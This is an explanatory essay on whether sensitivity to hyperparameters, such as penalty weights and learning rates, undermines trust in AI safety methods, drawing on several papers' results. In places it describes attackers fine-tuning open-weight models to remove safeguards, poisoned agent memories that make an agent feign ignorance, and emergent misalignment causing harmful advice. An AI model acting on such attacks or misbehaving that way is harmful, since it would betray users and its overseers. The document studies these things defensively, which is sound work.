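# Hyperparameter sensitivity as evidence against a safety method

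## Hyperparameters, tuning and the dispute over fragile safety methods

A hyperparameter is a choice that someone makes before a machine-learning system trains, or outside the training itself, such as how large a step the training takes at each correction or how heavily it penalises a mistake. Each value of a hyperparameter is called a setting. Safety methods, meaning training procedures or interventions that aim to prevent a specified harmful behaviour of an AI system, also have hyperparameters. Some of these methods protect well at one setting and badly at the next, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to distrust them.

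A therapy chatbot makes a good first case. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a small language model to conduct sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. After each ten-turn conversation a second language model, acting as judge, scored the chatbot on nine therapeutic skills, each from 0 to 1. The judge also looked for four kinds of unsafe conduct: giving medical advice, and failing to respond to a crisis, to abuse or to a patient's trouble in functioning day to day. Training then pushed the chatbot towards conversations with a higher reward, where

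reward = sum of the nine skill scores − λ × number of kinds of unsafe conduct found

λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, the number of points subtracted for each kind of unsafe conduct. Huang and colleagues tried four settings. With λ at 0, the chatbot's average skill rose from 0.16 to 0.53 during training, but its rate of unsafe conduct also rose, from 0.38 to 0.43. With λ at 0.1, the rate of unsafe conduct fell to 0.13, and skill ended slightly higher, at 0.59. At 0.2 and 1.0, the penalties often pushed the total reward below zero early in training, the updates became unstable, and the chatbot explored too few ways of responding.

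A penalty weight of 0.1 worked, but 0.2 was too high and 1 was far too high. Huang and colleagues did not test 0.01. At that weight, a violation would subtract only 0.01 points from a total that can reach nine, so the result would probably resemble having no penalty. That is a guess from the arithmetic, though, and 0.1 also looks small on that scale even though it worked.

*BSO* (2026), a paper on making chatbots harmless while keeping them helpful, describes a small penalty as too weak to move the model away from unsafe responses, and a large one as making it avoid anything risky with no further gain in harmlessness. *RLNVR* (2025) used separate penalties for faults including echoing, repetition and empty replies, and together they outweighed the rewards. The model collapsed into echoing simple text, because that was the output least likely to incur a penalty. Cutting the penalties by 60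 to 75 per cent fixed the problem.

### Training, tuning and the validation set

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in that formula that training adjusts. Most parameters are called weights, but a penalty weight is a hyperparameter, not one of these parameters. In ordinary training, a program feeds the model an example, calculates a loss (a number that grows as the output gets further from the wanted one), adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training by reward, as with the therapy chatbot, works the same way except that the program adjusts the parameters to raise the reward.

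Many safety methods add a penalty to this loop. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use the plainest form:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

Their penalty grows whenever training strengthens internal features of the model that they had linked to harmful behaviour. A person has to choose λ. Neither λ nor the penalty can be negative, so a training program free to adjust λ along with the parameters could lower the total by setting λ to 0, which would switch the safety method off.

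A penalty weight means little outside its own formula, because each penalty has its own units. Huang and colleagues settled on 0.1, *BSO* uses settings from 5 to 50, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu go up to 13,000. The trade-off with task performance also differs between methods. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could raise their weight a long way with only a moderate loss in task performance, so the therapy chatbot is not a sound basis for generalizing about penalties.

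Penalty weights are only the most visible hyperparameters. Formánek (2025), in *Are hyperparameters vibes?*, defines a hyperparameter as any implicit or explicit choice that must be made before an algorithm can run, and the list he borrows from the computer scientist Ben Recht includes the random seed and the bugs in the code. He says that in practice some come built into the algorithm and everybody ignores them, some follow convention, and some get a proper search. The therapy example shows this mix, since Huang and colleagues gave the nine skills equal importance without searching and tuned one coefficient, λ.

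The description of a method therefore leaves much unspecified. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm "fully-specified" once it has a particular configuration of hyperparameters. They compare an algorithm to a species of rat, and a fully-specified algorithm to one of its subspecies. Similarly, a fully specified method is a safety method together with a setting for every hyperparameter, or with a rule that fixes the settings from information the user has.

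Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best on some measurement. Researchers usually divide the data into three parts. They train the model on the training set. Because a model can do well on those examples by memorising them, they compare settings on a separate validation set. The setting that scores best in a long comparison does so partly by luck, so its validation score overstates how well it works. To get a more accurate figure, researchers evaluate it once at the end on the test set, which they have not used before.

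The search itself goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a range of values for each hyperparameter.
2. Train a model at every combination (a grid search), or at a random sample of the combinations.
3. Score each model on the validation set and keep the best.
4. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and go on.
5. Train again at the chosen setting with new random seeds, since two runs of one fully specified method can differ by chance.

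Patterson and colleagues particularly recommend the last two steps. These steps are easy to skip because every point on the grid requires a training run. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) ran 100 configurations of each method with five seeds each, or 500 runs per method. Huang and colleagues estimate that their main run cost about $700, for a model that is tiny by current standards. At that price, 500 runs would cost about $350,000.

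Costs like these affect what people measure while they tune. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) used a cheap substitute score during its search and a language-model judge only for the finished models. For one method, the researchers rejected the top-scoring trial and took the runner-up because the model had not forgotten enough, which the score did not reflect. There was a similar gap for the therapy chatbot, whose rate of unsafe conduct after training was 0.13 according to the judge that had supplied the rewards but 0.20 according to human raters.

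### Fine-tuning, distribution shift, unlearning and tampering

Most work on large models is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to suit it to a task or make it safer. Fine-tuning has its own hyperparameters, including the learning rate (the size of each correction) and the number of passes through the new data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tuned on and the data it receives in use. The therapy chatbot was trained on about 13,000 artificial profiles that a program had expanded from 106 originals, so it would face a shift as soon as it was used with real patients. A shift does not always cause harm. When it does, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, calls the result an out-of-distribution failure in its glossary.

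Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, such as somebody's private data or the details of a dangerous technique, while keeping the rest. These two aims conflict, and a hyperparameter usually sets the balance between them. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), for instance, raising a single weight λ preserves more of the model's other abilities but leaves more of the unwanted material in place.

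Developers build tamper-resistant safeguards into a model's weights in the hope that they will survive later changes to those weights. Open-weight models need these safeguards most, because anyone can download and fine-tune the models, including people who want to remove the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper resistance among its goals, and adds that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model might do after realistic tampering.

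### Who chooses the settings, and what they can measure

The inventor of a method is the first to choose its hyperparameters, and usually does so under the best conditions. The inventor has picked a failure to work on, has a benchmark for it, and can measure after every run whether the failure has gone away. Some papers acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tuned each unlearning method separately for each unlearning task, until its accuracy came close to that of a retrained model. The paper assumed that a company running the model could adapt its settings to whatever data it had to remove, and conceded that this might be hard.

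The developer, often a company that trains a model and offers it to customers, chooses next and sees less. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, study a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model through an online interface. The danger there is emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly far outside the narrow subject. A model that has trained on insecure computer code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. One defence they examine is again a penalty:

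total loss = task loss + λ × divergence from the original model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities for possible next words have moved from those of the original model, which the developer presumes to be safe. A large λ holds the model close to its old behaviour, so it can also keep a customer's model from learning a legitimate task that requires new behaviour. The developer has to choose λ, or a rule for setting it, while the customer supplies the data. The developer can test the defence on its own datasets but not on what future customers will upload, and Kaczér and colleagues warn that the uploaded data alone may show little sign of trouble.

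A later user's choices depend on the access that the developer grants. Someone who only chats with a hosted model sets nothing in its training. A customer with fine-tuning access supplies the data and perhaps a few settings. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything that happens to their copy from then on, and the developer cannot recall the copies or be sure that anyone will install a correction. Later users can also see how the model behaves where they use it, which earlier parties could not see. These users include attackers, who can check whether a safeguard has failed and, if it has not, try again with a different learning rate.

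A deployer is whoever must choose the settings and then rely on the result in use. The deployer may be the inventor, the developer or a later user with a product to run, and does not always know which failures to look for. The International AI Safety Report uses "open-ended domains" to mean contexts with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. An unseen failure is one that occurs in use and that nobody could measure when the settings were chosen.

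The difference between seen and unseen can be slight. In the 116 conversations that Huang and colleagues used to check their judge, no chatbot had given medical advice, so those conversations could not show whether the judge would catch it. Because medical advice was already on their list, they were able to test for it by adding a piece of medical advice to each of 30 conversations, and the judge caught all 30.

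### The dispute

One side holds that a method which works only under careful tuning cannot be trusted against unseen failures, because the deployer has nothing to tune on. Related but weaker complaints are common in the literature on unlearning. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that practical systems should stay stable when their settings are modestly off, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) objects that settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail on another, so the search has to be repeated. The other side answers that all deep learning needs tuning, so the need for it is not a reason to distrust any particular method. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of unlearning methods for models that handle both images and text requires a separate search for each method. People on this side also reply that researchers often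 repair fragility once they have found it. *UnlearningSoup*, for example, proposes to replace most of the repeated search by blending the weights of several models.

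## What it means for a method to be sensitive, and how sensitivity is measured

Unlearning researchers complain that some methods break when a setting is slightly off, and that some settings fail on a new model or dataset. People call both problems hyperparameter sensitivity, but a method can have either one without the other.

A method's working window is the range of settings within which it gives the protection claimed for it. The window is narrow if the results collapse when a setting is slightly off. With the therapy chatbot, a penalty weight of 0.1 was inside the window, while 0 and 0.2 were outside it. Finding a narrow window takes effort, but on a fixed task this mainly requires money, and whoever finds a setting that works can keep using it.

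Window drift is how far the working window moves when the model, the data or the failure changes. It is often the worse problem for a deployer, because settings tuned carefully on one model can still fall outside the window on the next.

People also call a method sensitive when its protection depends on choices the deployer cannot control by tuning the method, such as the learning rate an attacker uses to fine-tune a downloaded model.

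The effect of drift depends on the width of the window. Suppose a penalty works at weights from 0.05 to 0.5 on one model and from 0.1 to 1 on another. The window has moved up by a factor of two, but a weight of 0.2 works on both. If the windows ran from 0.09 to 0.11 and from 0.18 to 0.22, the same shift would leave no weight that works on both.

### The sensitivity curve

Researchers usually show a working window with a sensitivity curve. They vary one hyperparameter, hold the others fixed, and plot the average performance at each setting. Each setting needs several training runs, so a curve with 10 settings and 30 runs at each requires 300 runs.

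Patterson and colleagues call the algorithm in such a plot partially specified, because every hyperparameter is set except the one on the horizontal axis. Each point on the curve is a fully specified algorithm, which is the only kind that can run. A safety claim such as "Our penalty prevents the harmful behaviour" is about a partially specified method, but the experiment behind it may have tested only one fully specified version.

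Patterson and colleagues conclude that choosing a setting for deployment will not be hard if the curve is reasonably flat over a wide range, but might be if performance changes a lot within a narrow region. Inferring the difficulty of deployment from the width of the range of good settings requires an assumption about how much that range shifts between environments. A flat curve is reassuring because a setting can still perform well if the range shifts, but a sharp curve in one environment does not show that the peak would be at a different setting in another.

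The shape of the curve also depends on which settings the researcher tried. Patterson and colleagues warn that a sharp V may come from testing too few settings over too wide a range, which skips most of the good region. The therapy chatbot's four weights (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0) would give a sharp curve whether the good region ran from 0.02 to 0.19 or only from 0.09 to 0.11.

It is easier to show that a method is sensitive than that it is insensitive. Two nearby settings with very different results are enough to show sensitivity, if each is run enough times. Patterson and colleagues say that showing insensitivity convincingly would require testing many values across a wide range, and possibly in several environments. A curve for one hyperparameter also doesn't show how it interacts with the ones held fixed. A researcher can instead try random combinations of values for all the hyperparameters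 and measure how much performance varies, but this gives much less detail about any one of them.

None of this helps much if the deployer cannot experiment. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm controlling a data centre's cooling, where trying even a handful of settings on the live system may be unrealistic. Such a deployer needs a fully specified algorithm from the start. One strategy is to tune on a few tasks and use the same settings for the rest, as researchers have done by tuning on five of the 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark. But researchers have little understanding of how to choose those tasks, and a sensitivity curve from one game cannot show whether its best setting would suit the others.

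### A measure of reliance on retuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that addresses this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting in an environment, such as a game or a simulated body, and collecting rewards. Adkins et al. call an algorithm sensitive if it needs a lot of separate tuning in each environment to perform well.

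Rewards in different environments have different scales. In their experiments, a good result is above 2,000 in an environment called Halfcheetah and about 35 in one called Swimmer, so an average of the raw numbers would mostly reflect Halfcheetah. They therefore rescale performance within each environment:

normalised score = (average performance − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

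The percentiles come from all the results they observed in that environment. A poor result scores around 0 and a very good one around 1. Sensitivity is then the difference between two averages:

Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

Here Γ(e, h) is the normalised score in environment e with the combination of settings h, and |E| is the number of environments. The first term is the average score using the best combination for each environment. The second is the highest average score that any single combination achieves across all environments. Φ is the first term minus the second, so it measures how much of the performance depends on retuning. It cannot be negative, because someone tuning separately could still choose the same combination in every environment.

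Chance can inflate this measure, just as it inflates the best validation score in a long search. If 100 combinations truly performed equally well, a different one would score highest in each environment by luck, and Φ would be above zero. Running each combination many times reduces this error.

### Two methods compared

An invented example shows how the measure behaves. Methods A and B each have one hyperparameter with two settings, and there are two environments.

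| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| A, setting 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B, setting 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| B, setting 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With separate tuning for each environment, A outperforms B, scoring 0.90 in both environments while B averages 0.725. With one fixed setting, A scores at most 0.60 and does worse than B, which still scores 0.725. The sensitivity of A is therefore 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the sensitivity of B is zero.

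B still works well only in a narrow range of settings. Moving from setting 1 to setting 2 lowers its score by 0.55 in one environment and 0.40 in the other, and a sensitivity curve for B would look alarming in both. Its sensitivity is zero because the same setting is best in both environments. A's good ranges are just as narrow, but they differ between environments. Someone who could tune only in environment 1 would pick setting 1 for either method, and in environment 2 would then score 0.20 with A and 0.70 with B.

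Zero sensitivity is reassuring only if the deployer can find the right setting. A deployer who could not tune at all and chose a setting by coin toss would average 0.575 with A and 0.4875 with B. The measure assumes that someone has already found the best fixed setting, so it leaves out the disadvantage of having only a narrow range of good settings.

Averaging can also hide a bad result. The best fixed setting for A averages 0.60, but scores only 0.30 in environment 1. If these were scores for a safety method, and the environments were two kinds of attack, the deployer would probably care more about the 0.30. If we use the lowest score instead of the average, A gets 0.90 with separate tuning and 0.30 with its best fixed setting, so its gap doubles to 0.60, while B still has no gap.

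A useless method that scored 0.1 everywhere would have a sensitivity of zero, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity against the separately tuned score.

### Normalisation and PPO

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and to six variants that use normalisation. Normalisation rescales numbers used in training, such as the program's observations or its estimate of how good an action was. Researchers had expected normalisation to make tuning easier because it evens out differences in scale between environments.

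The experiment varied four hyperparameters: two step sizes, the weight on a bonus for trying varied actions, and a parameter that affects how the program estimates future rewards. Each had five possible settings, giving 625 combinations. Adkins and colleagues ran each of the seven algorithms 200 times with every combination in each of five simulated environments, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

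None of the six variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Three of them rescale the program's estimate of how much better an action is than its usual choice. All three raised both the separately tuned score and the sensitivity, but in two of them the sensitivity rose more than the score. The score with one fixed combination of hyperparameters equals the separately tuned score minus the sensitivity, so those two variants score higher than plain PPO in a benchmark that allows separate tuning, but lower when the user has to keep one combination.

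Another variant compresses large reward estimates. It lowered performance and may have slightly raised sensitivity, though Adkins and colleagues suggest that reward sizes may not have differed enough across their environments for its benefit to appear. Rescaling the observations may have slightly reduced sensitivity, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

The settings Adkins and colleagues list for plain PPO, which appear to be the best they found, differ between environments. The weight on the bonus for varied actions is 0.001 in two environments, 0.01 in two others and 0.1 in the fifth. That coefficient, which varies a hundredfold, plays much the same part in its formula as the penalty weights in safety methods. They were somewhat surprised to find so much sensitivity across fairly similar environments.

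They are careful not to overstate the result. The measure depends on the set of environments, and theirs all came from one family of simulated bodies. Someone could make an algorithm look insensitive by adding several easy environments in which every combination of settings does well, although the rescaling of scores would partly counteract this. The measure also depends on the spacing of the settings and the method of rescaling. When they repeated the analysis with each environment left out in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO, which is some reassurance that no single environment produced the result.

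Adkins and colleagues dropped any combination of hyperparameters that made an algorithm diverge (its training numbers ran out of control) in more than 10 per cent of runs. They scored each remaining combination by its average over the runs that did not diverge, so a combination that diverges in 8 per cent of runs can still score very well. This choice would matter more for a safety method than for controlling a simulated cheetah, because the runs left out might be the ones to worry about.

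### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity when one has a single awkward hyperparameter and the other has dozens that interact. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that someone must tune separately in each environment to keep 95 per cent of the fully tuned score. In symbols,

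d = n − k

where n is the number of hyperparameters and k is the largest number that can stay at their best fixed settings in every environment while the average score remains at or above 95 per cent of the separately tuned average. In the invented example, d is 1 for method A, because its fixed score of 0.60 is far below 95 per cent of 0.90. For method B, d is 0.

The number of hyperparameters that need tuning matters because each one multiplies the combinations in a full search. With five settings each, tuning one hyperparameter takes five combinations and tuning four takes 625. Some of the PPO variants gained little after the three most useful hyperparameters were tuned, while others improved almost linearly up to all four. Of the two variants whose sensitivity had risen by more than their score, one did better than the other when only a few hyperparameters could be tuned.

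A more recent experiment, with more algorithms and tasks, suggests that the number of hyperparameters that need tuning can be low in each environment and still high overall. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports the results of training programs with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. On tasks such as controlling a simulated robot, the three most influential hyperparameters typically accounted for 54 to 78 per cent of the total association between settings and scores, but the most influential ones often differed between datasets. For an algorithm called ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions planned at a time mattered most on five of the datasets. Effective dimensionality counts a hyperparameter if it needs changing in any environment, so it could be high even for an algorithm that needs only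 one or two adjustments in each.

The same experiment is a reason not to exaggerate drift. The researchers took the best 10 per cent of combinations from a set of environments, used the median setting of each numerical hyperparameter, and tried the result in 25 held-out environments. The typical score rose from 0.47 with the existing library defaults to 0.70, compared with 0.93 for full tuning in each environment. One fixed combination thus achieved about half the gain of full tuning. Good settings for different tasks often overlapped, but not completely. Among the best quarter of combinations for a given task, the choice of settings made about as much difference as the random seed, so there was usually a region in which further tuning hardly mattered.

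### Width and drift can come apart

In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) measured something close to both width and drift for four optimizers, the rules that use a loss to update a model's parameters. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each optimizer on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed for the task by the time taken to reach a target. They extrapolated some of the runs that didn't reach the target in time, and gave a score of zero to any run that would need more than twice the allowed time.

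They counted a combination as a failure if its average score over the nine tasks was 0.20 or less. They also calculated retention, which is the best average score that any single combination achieved, divided by the average score when each task was tuned separately.

| Optimizer | Hyperparameters varied | Combinations that failed | Score tuned per task | Best single combination | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
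| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% |

Almost any hyperparameter combination gave an acceptable result with DiLoCo, while most failed with NAdamW. Yet NAdamW kept slightly more of its tuned performance than DiLoCo with one combination used everywhere. Muon failed about as often as NAdamW but kept much less of its tuned performance. The number of failing combinations would not have been enough to predict how well the best one would perform everywhere.

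The failure rate is an imperfect measure of width. It partly reflects drift, because a combination that did well on only one task would usually count as a failure, and it also depends on the ranges that Kasimbeg and colleagues chose to search. Still, the gap between 1 and 70 per cent is very large for two optimizers with similar retention. DiLoCo was the best choice for someone with at most five tries, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it as the number of tries grew.

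The drift was sometimes large. For NAdamW, the learning rates in the best 5 per cent of combinations barely overlapped between two speech-recognition models trained on the same recordings. These ranges are rough, because the best 5 per cent is only five combinations out of 100. But if the best learning rates can shift that far when only the model changes, a developer who switches to a newer model has a reason to check the old settings.

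Retention is a ratio, whereas Adkins and colleagues use subtraction, and the choice can change the ranking. AdEMAMix has the lowest retention, but Muon has the largest gap under subtraction, at 1.05 compared with 0.82 for AdEMAMix. (These gaps are differences in speed, so they are not on the same scale as the PPO results.) The less sensitive method is also not always the one to choose. Muon retained less than DiLoCo but scored higher with a single combination of settings, 0.927 to 0.786. A deployer who has to fix the settings should look at the single-combination score first. Sensitivity helps to explain why that score is lower than the published best.

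### What a short sweep tests

Kasimbeg and colleagues tested optimizers, and papers that propose safety methods often include a much smaller test. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. The agents in this paper can also consult a store of memories. An attacker can plant a false memory containing an instruction, for example to answer "I don't know" to a question the agent could have answered. MIND uses a small classifier to examine each memory the agent retrieves and remove those that look poisoned.

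Two weights in the classifier's training loss balance the main goal against other aims. The first controls how strongly training compresses the information the classifier uses. The second controls how strongly training ties harmless memories to the user's original request. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for the first weight with the second at 0.2, then values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the second with the first at 0.001. One combination appears in both series, so they tested five in all, on one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, StrategyQA, with one model, GPT-4o-mini.

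| Measure | No defence | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 55.28% | 25.14% | 29.14% |
| Retrievals that returned a poisoned memory | 44.49% | 26.22% | 27.17% |
| Poisoned memories that influenced the agent once retrieved | 72.63% | 48.65% | 50.35% |

This is decent evidence that the window is not narrow in these two directions. The compression weight varied by a factor of 100, and even the worst result on each measure kept at least 86 per cent of the best one's improvement. The differences are still large enough to change how MIND ranks against other defences. At its chosen setting, MIND had the second-lowest rate of wrong answers among the six defences tested on this model and benchmark, but at the worst of the five settings it would have ranked fifth.

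The sweep doesn't test for drift, because all five combinations faced the same model, benchmark and type of attack. Liu and colleagues did try their chosen weights with four models on two benchmarks, StrategyQA and MMLU, and the defence reduced the retrieval of poisoned memories on StrategyQA for every model. This is some evidence that one pair of weights works in several settings. But they tried the other weights in only one setting, so the results don't show whether the window moved. To find out, they could run the other four combinations on the seven remaining pairs of model and benchmark, which is 28 more tests. That would probably need little or no new training, since the classifier is separate from the agent it protects.

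The sweep also leaves out the decision threshold, which determines when the classifier treats a memory as poisoned. It was 0.8 on StrategyQA and 0.58 on MMLU. A threshold of 0.7 might have worked on both, and Liu and colleagues do not report results with the two thresholds exchanged, so the difference does not prove that the range of workable thresholds moved. The type of attack changed along with the benchmark, so it is also unclear which of them called for a different threshold. This matters to a deployer, who can see what task their agent is doing but, in the scenario that Liu and colleagues describe, does not know what kind of attack to expect.

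## The argument from failures nobody can tune against

A deployer who does not know what kind of attack to expect still has to choose the settings. The argument against fragile safety methods begins there, and it has four premises:

1. The method protects only inside a working window.
2. Finding the window requires measuring the failure that the method should prevent.
3. Nobody can measure the failure that matters before deployment.
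4. No stand-in failure locates the window well enough. (A stand-in failure is a known, measurable failure that people tune on in place of the unseen one.)

If all four hold, the deployer cannot know that the method is working.

Suppose a company wants to use a penalty to stop its model from deceiving people in long business negotiations. It cannot stage enough realistic negotiations to count the deceptions, so it tunes the penalty weight on short quizzes, where it can count false answers. A weight of 0.1 removes nearly all the false answers. If negotiations need a weight of at least 0.5, the company releases a model with little protection against deception in negotiations and cannot tell from the quiz results.

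The company might also be lucky, because an unchecked setting can still be a good one. The conclusion is only about what the deployer can know. Rejecting the method outright takes a separate argument that a method is not worth using if nobody can know that it works.

### Versions in print

No published text seems to state the whole argument, but several come near it.

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* comes closest to this argument. It calls for stability when settings are modestly off, and its own stress test, which raised and lowered the learning rate by a factor of about three, suggests what "modestly" means. But the paper presents this as a standard for good engineering and does not connect it to failures that nobody has seen.

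In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) similarly wants a proposal for a safe AI system to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system becomes more or less capable than its designers assumed. In one of his examples, a system's restrictions give its best strategy a side effect that its designers like, but a more capable version finds a way around the restrictions and the side effect disappears. He worries about such failures because he expects capabilities to grow a lot, and quickly.

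Garrabrant is writing about how capable a system is, not about its training settings. The closest link is his third type of robustness, to relative scale. If one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, the system may depend on the two being about equally powerful. A penalty weight also sets a balance, and a more capable model might upset one tuned on a weaker model, but this is only an analogy. Garrabrant also concedes that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without much of it and take care not to push them too far.

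Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) argues that one question in Garrabrant's post deserves more attention, which is whether a solution keeps working when the AI is not optimal or perfect. A safety method that needs exactly the right penalty weight has a similar weakness, because it fails when the tuning is imperfect.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that developers write a "training story" for each model, describing the model they hope to get, why it would be safe, and why their training should produce it. *A Distillation of Evan Hubinger's Training Stories for SERI* applies the idea to several proposals and asks how easily changes in the story would undermine the value of a piece of research. Hubinger's original post, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, also asks for sensitivity analyses of how far training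 would miss its target if the reasons for expecting a safe model were slightly wrong. A slightly wrong hyperparameter would be one such error. However, the distillation's examples are about what a model learns and what designers can inspect, not hyperparameters.

All these authors want a margin for error. None argues that an unseen failure makes the margin impossible to check, so the premises need support from elsewhere.

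### Does the method really have a narrow window?

Almost every method trivially works only within some range of settings, since a penalty weight of zero does nothing and an enormous one ruins the model. The premise supports the argument only if that range is narrow enough to miss.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared two unlearning methods, KL Min and RMU, on a model that handles images and text. The score was the model's performance on material it should keep, minus its performance on material it should forget. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min appeared to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. Someone who tested both methods only at the lower rate would have rejected KL Min, even though it does better at the higher rate.

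The paper attributes part of this sensitivity to the difficulty of unlearning in models that handle images. Researchers working on text-only models often use the same configuration for every method, which suggests either that the methods' ranges of workable settings are wide enough to overlap or that nobody has looked closely.

Other methods seem much less sensitive to their hyperparameters. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) presents a way to fine-tune a language model while limiting how often its safety gets worse than that of a reference model. The user chooses how much worsening to allow (τ), how often to tolerate more than that (α), and the slope of a ramp in the formula (β). The paper reports results for five values of τ, four of α and two of β. At the 90th percentile, where cases are bad but not the very worst, the results all fell within a small band.

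The paper describes the method as robust across two orders of magnitude of α and τ, which overstates the range a bit. α and the nonzero values of τ both ran from 0.01 to 0.2, a factor of 20, and the sweep covered only one model and one task. A factor of 20 is still a wide range, and if the result holds for other models and tasks, the argument gives little reason to doubt this method.

### Does finding the window require measuring the failure?

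A deployer cannot tell whether a penalty weight is high or low without training a model and seeing what happens. If they can see only how useful the model is, tuning will tend to set the weight too low, because the most useful model is often the one with no penalty. *UnlearningSoup* attributes the special difficulty of identifying good settings to the two conflicting aims of unlearning. A deployer who can measure only one of those aims cannot find the balance between them.

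Even methods designed to give guarantees need the measurement. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes how to certify settings with statistical tests. For each candidate setting λₖ, the user starts from a pessimistic hypothesis:

Hₖ: R(λₖ) > α

Here R(λₖ) is the risk at that setting and α is the highest risk the user will accept. The user certifies the setting only if the data make the hypothesis implausible, and adjusts for the number of settings tried, because trying more makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The risk can be an average, the probability that a loss exceeds a critical threshold, or the risk to one group of people.

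Suppose a failure either happens or doesn't, and the user wants its rate to stay below 1 per cent. To reject the pessimistic hypothesis at the usual 5 per cent level, the user needs 299 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. With ten candidate settings and the simplest correction for multiple tests, the number rises to 528 trials per setting. That many trials are easy to run if each is a question to a chatbot. But the user must be able to recognise the failure in each trial, the trials must resemble the conditions of use, and the guarantee covers only the risk that the user measured.

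Unlearning researchers often use information that a deployer would not have. In the stress test of *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, a run could stop once the model's predictions came close enough to those of a second model, retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Elsewhere the paper calls this comparison an oracle diagnostic, because anyone who had the retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. *UnAct* (2026) also used a retrained model to choose its settings, but it considers a rule that does not need one when the task is to remove a whole class of images. The rule accepts only settings at which the model never correctly labels an image of the removed class, and picks the one among them at which the model labels the other images best. This avoids the compute needed to retrain a second model, but it still requires measuring the failure.

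A deployer can get around the premise if one edge of the window is visible. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained models on a maze task in which the model could try for the goal or take a safe fallback that earned a reward, c. A larger c makes the model more cautious. When c was 0.8 and training sampled only 16 or 32 attempts before each update, the model collapsed into always taking the fallback. This collapse is noticeable without seeing a dangerous failure, so a deployer could increase the model's caution until it becomes useless and then reduce it slightly, without ever measuring the danger.

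This works only if the window lies right next to the visible edge. If the model becomes useless at a setting where it still isn't safe, there is no window to find, and the deployer would not know. The edge can also move with other settings. With 64 attempts per update, the model in the maze still reached the goal some of the time at the same c of 0.8. Experiments are needed to show whether rules of this kind find good settings in practice, and the next section discusses them. Reasoning alone can show that "measuring the failure" is too strong as a general requirement. The deployer needs to measure something that moves with the window, and the failure is only the most obvious candidate.

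### Can nobody measure the failure before deployment?

The simplest support for this premise is the difference in scale between testing and deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that developers might evaluate a system on thousands or even millions of inputs before deployment, and that the system may then encounter billions. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100 million uses. A test with a million inputs has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, while a billion uses would produce about ten failures. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need roughly three million trials with no failures for every setting under consideration.

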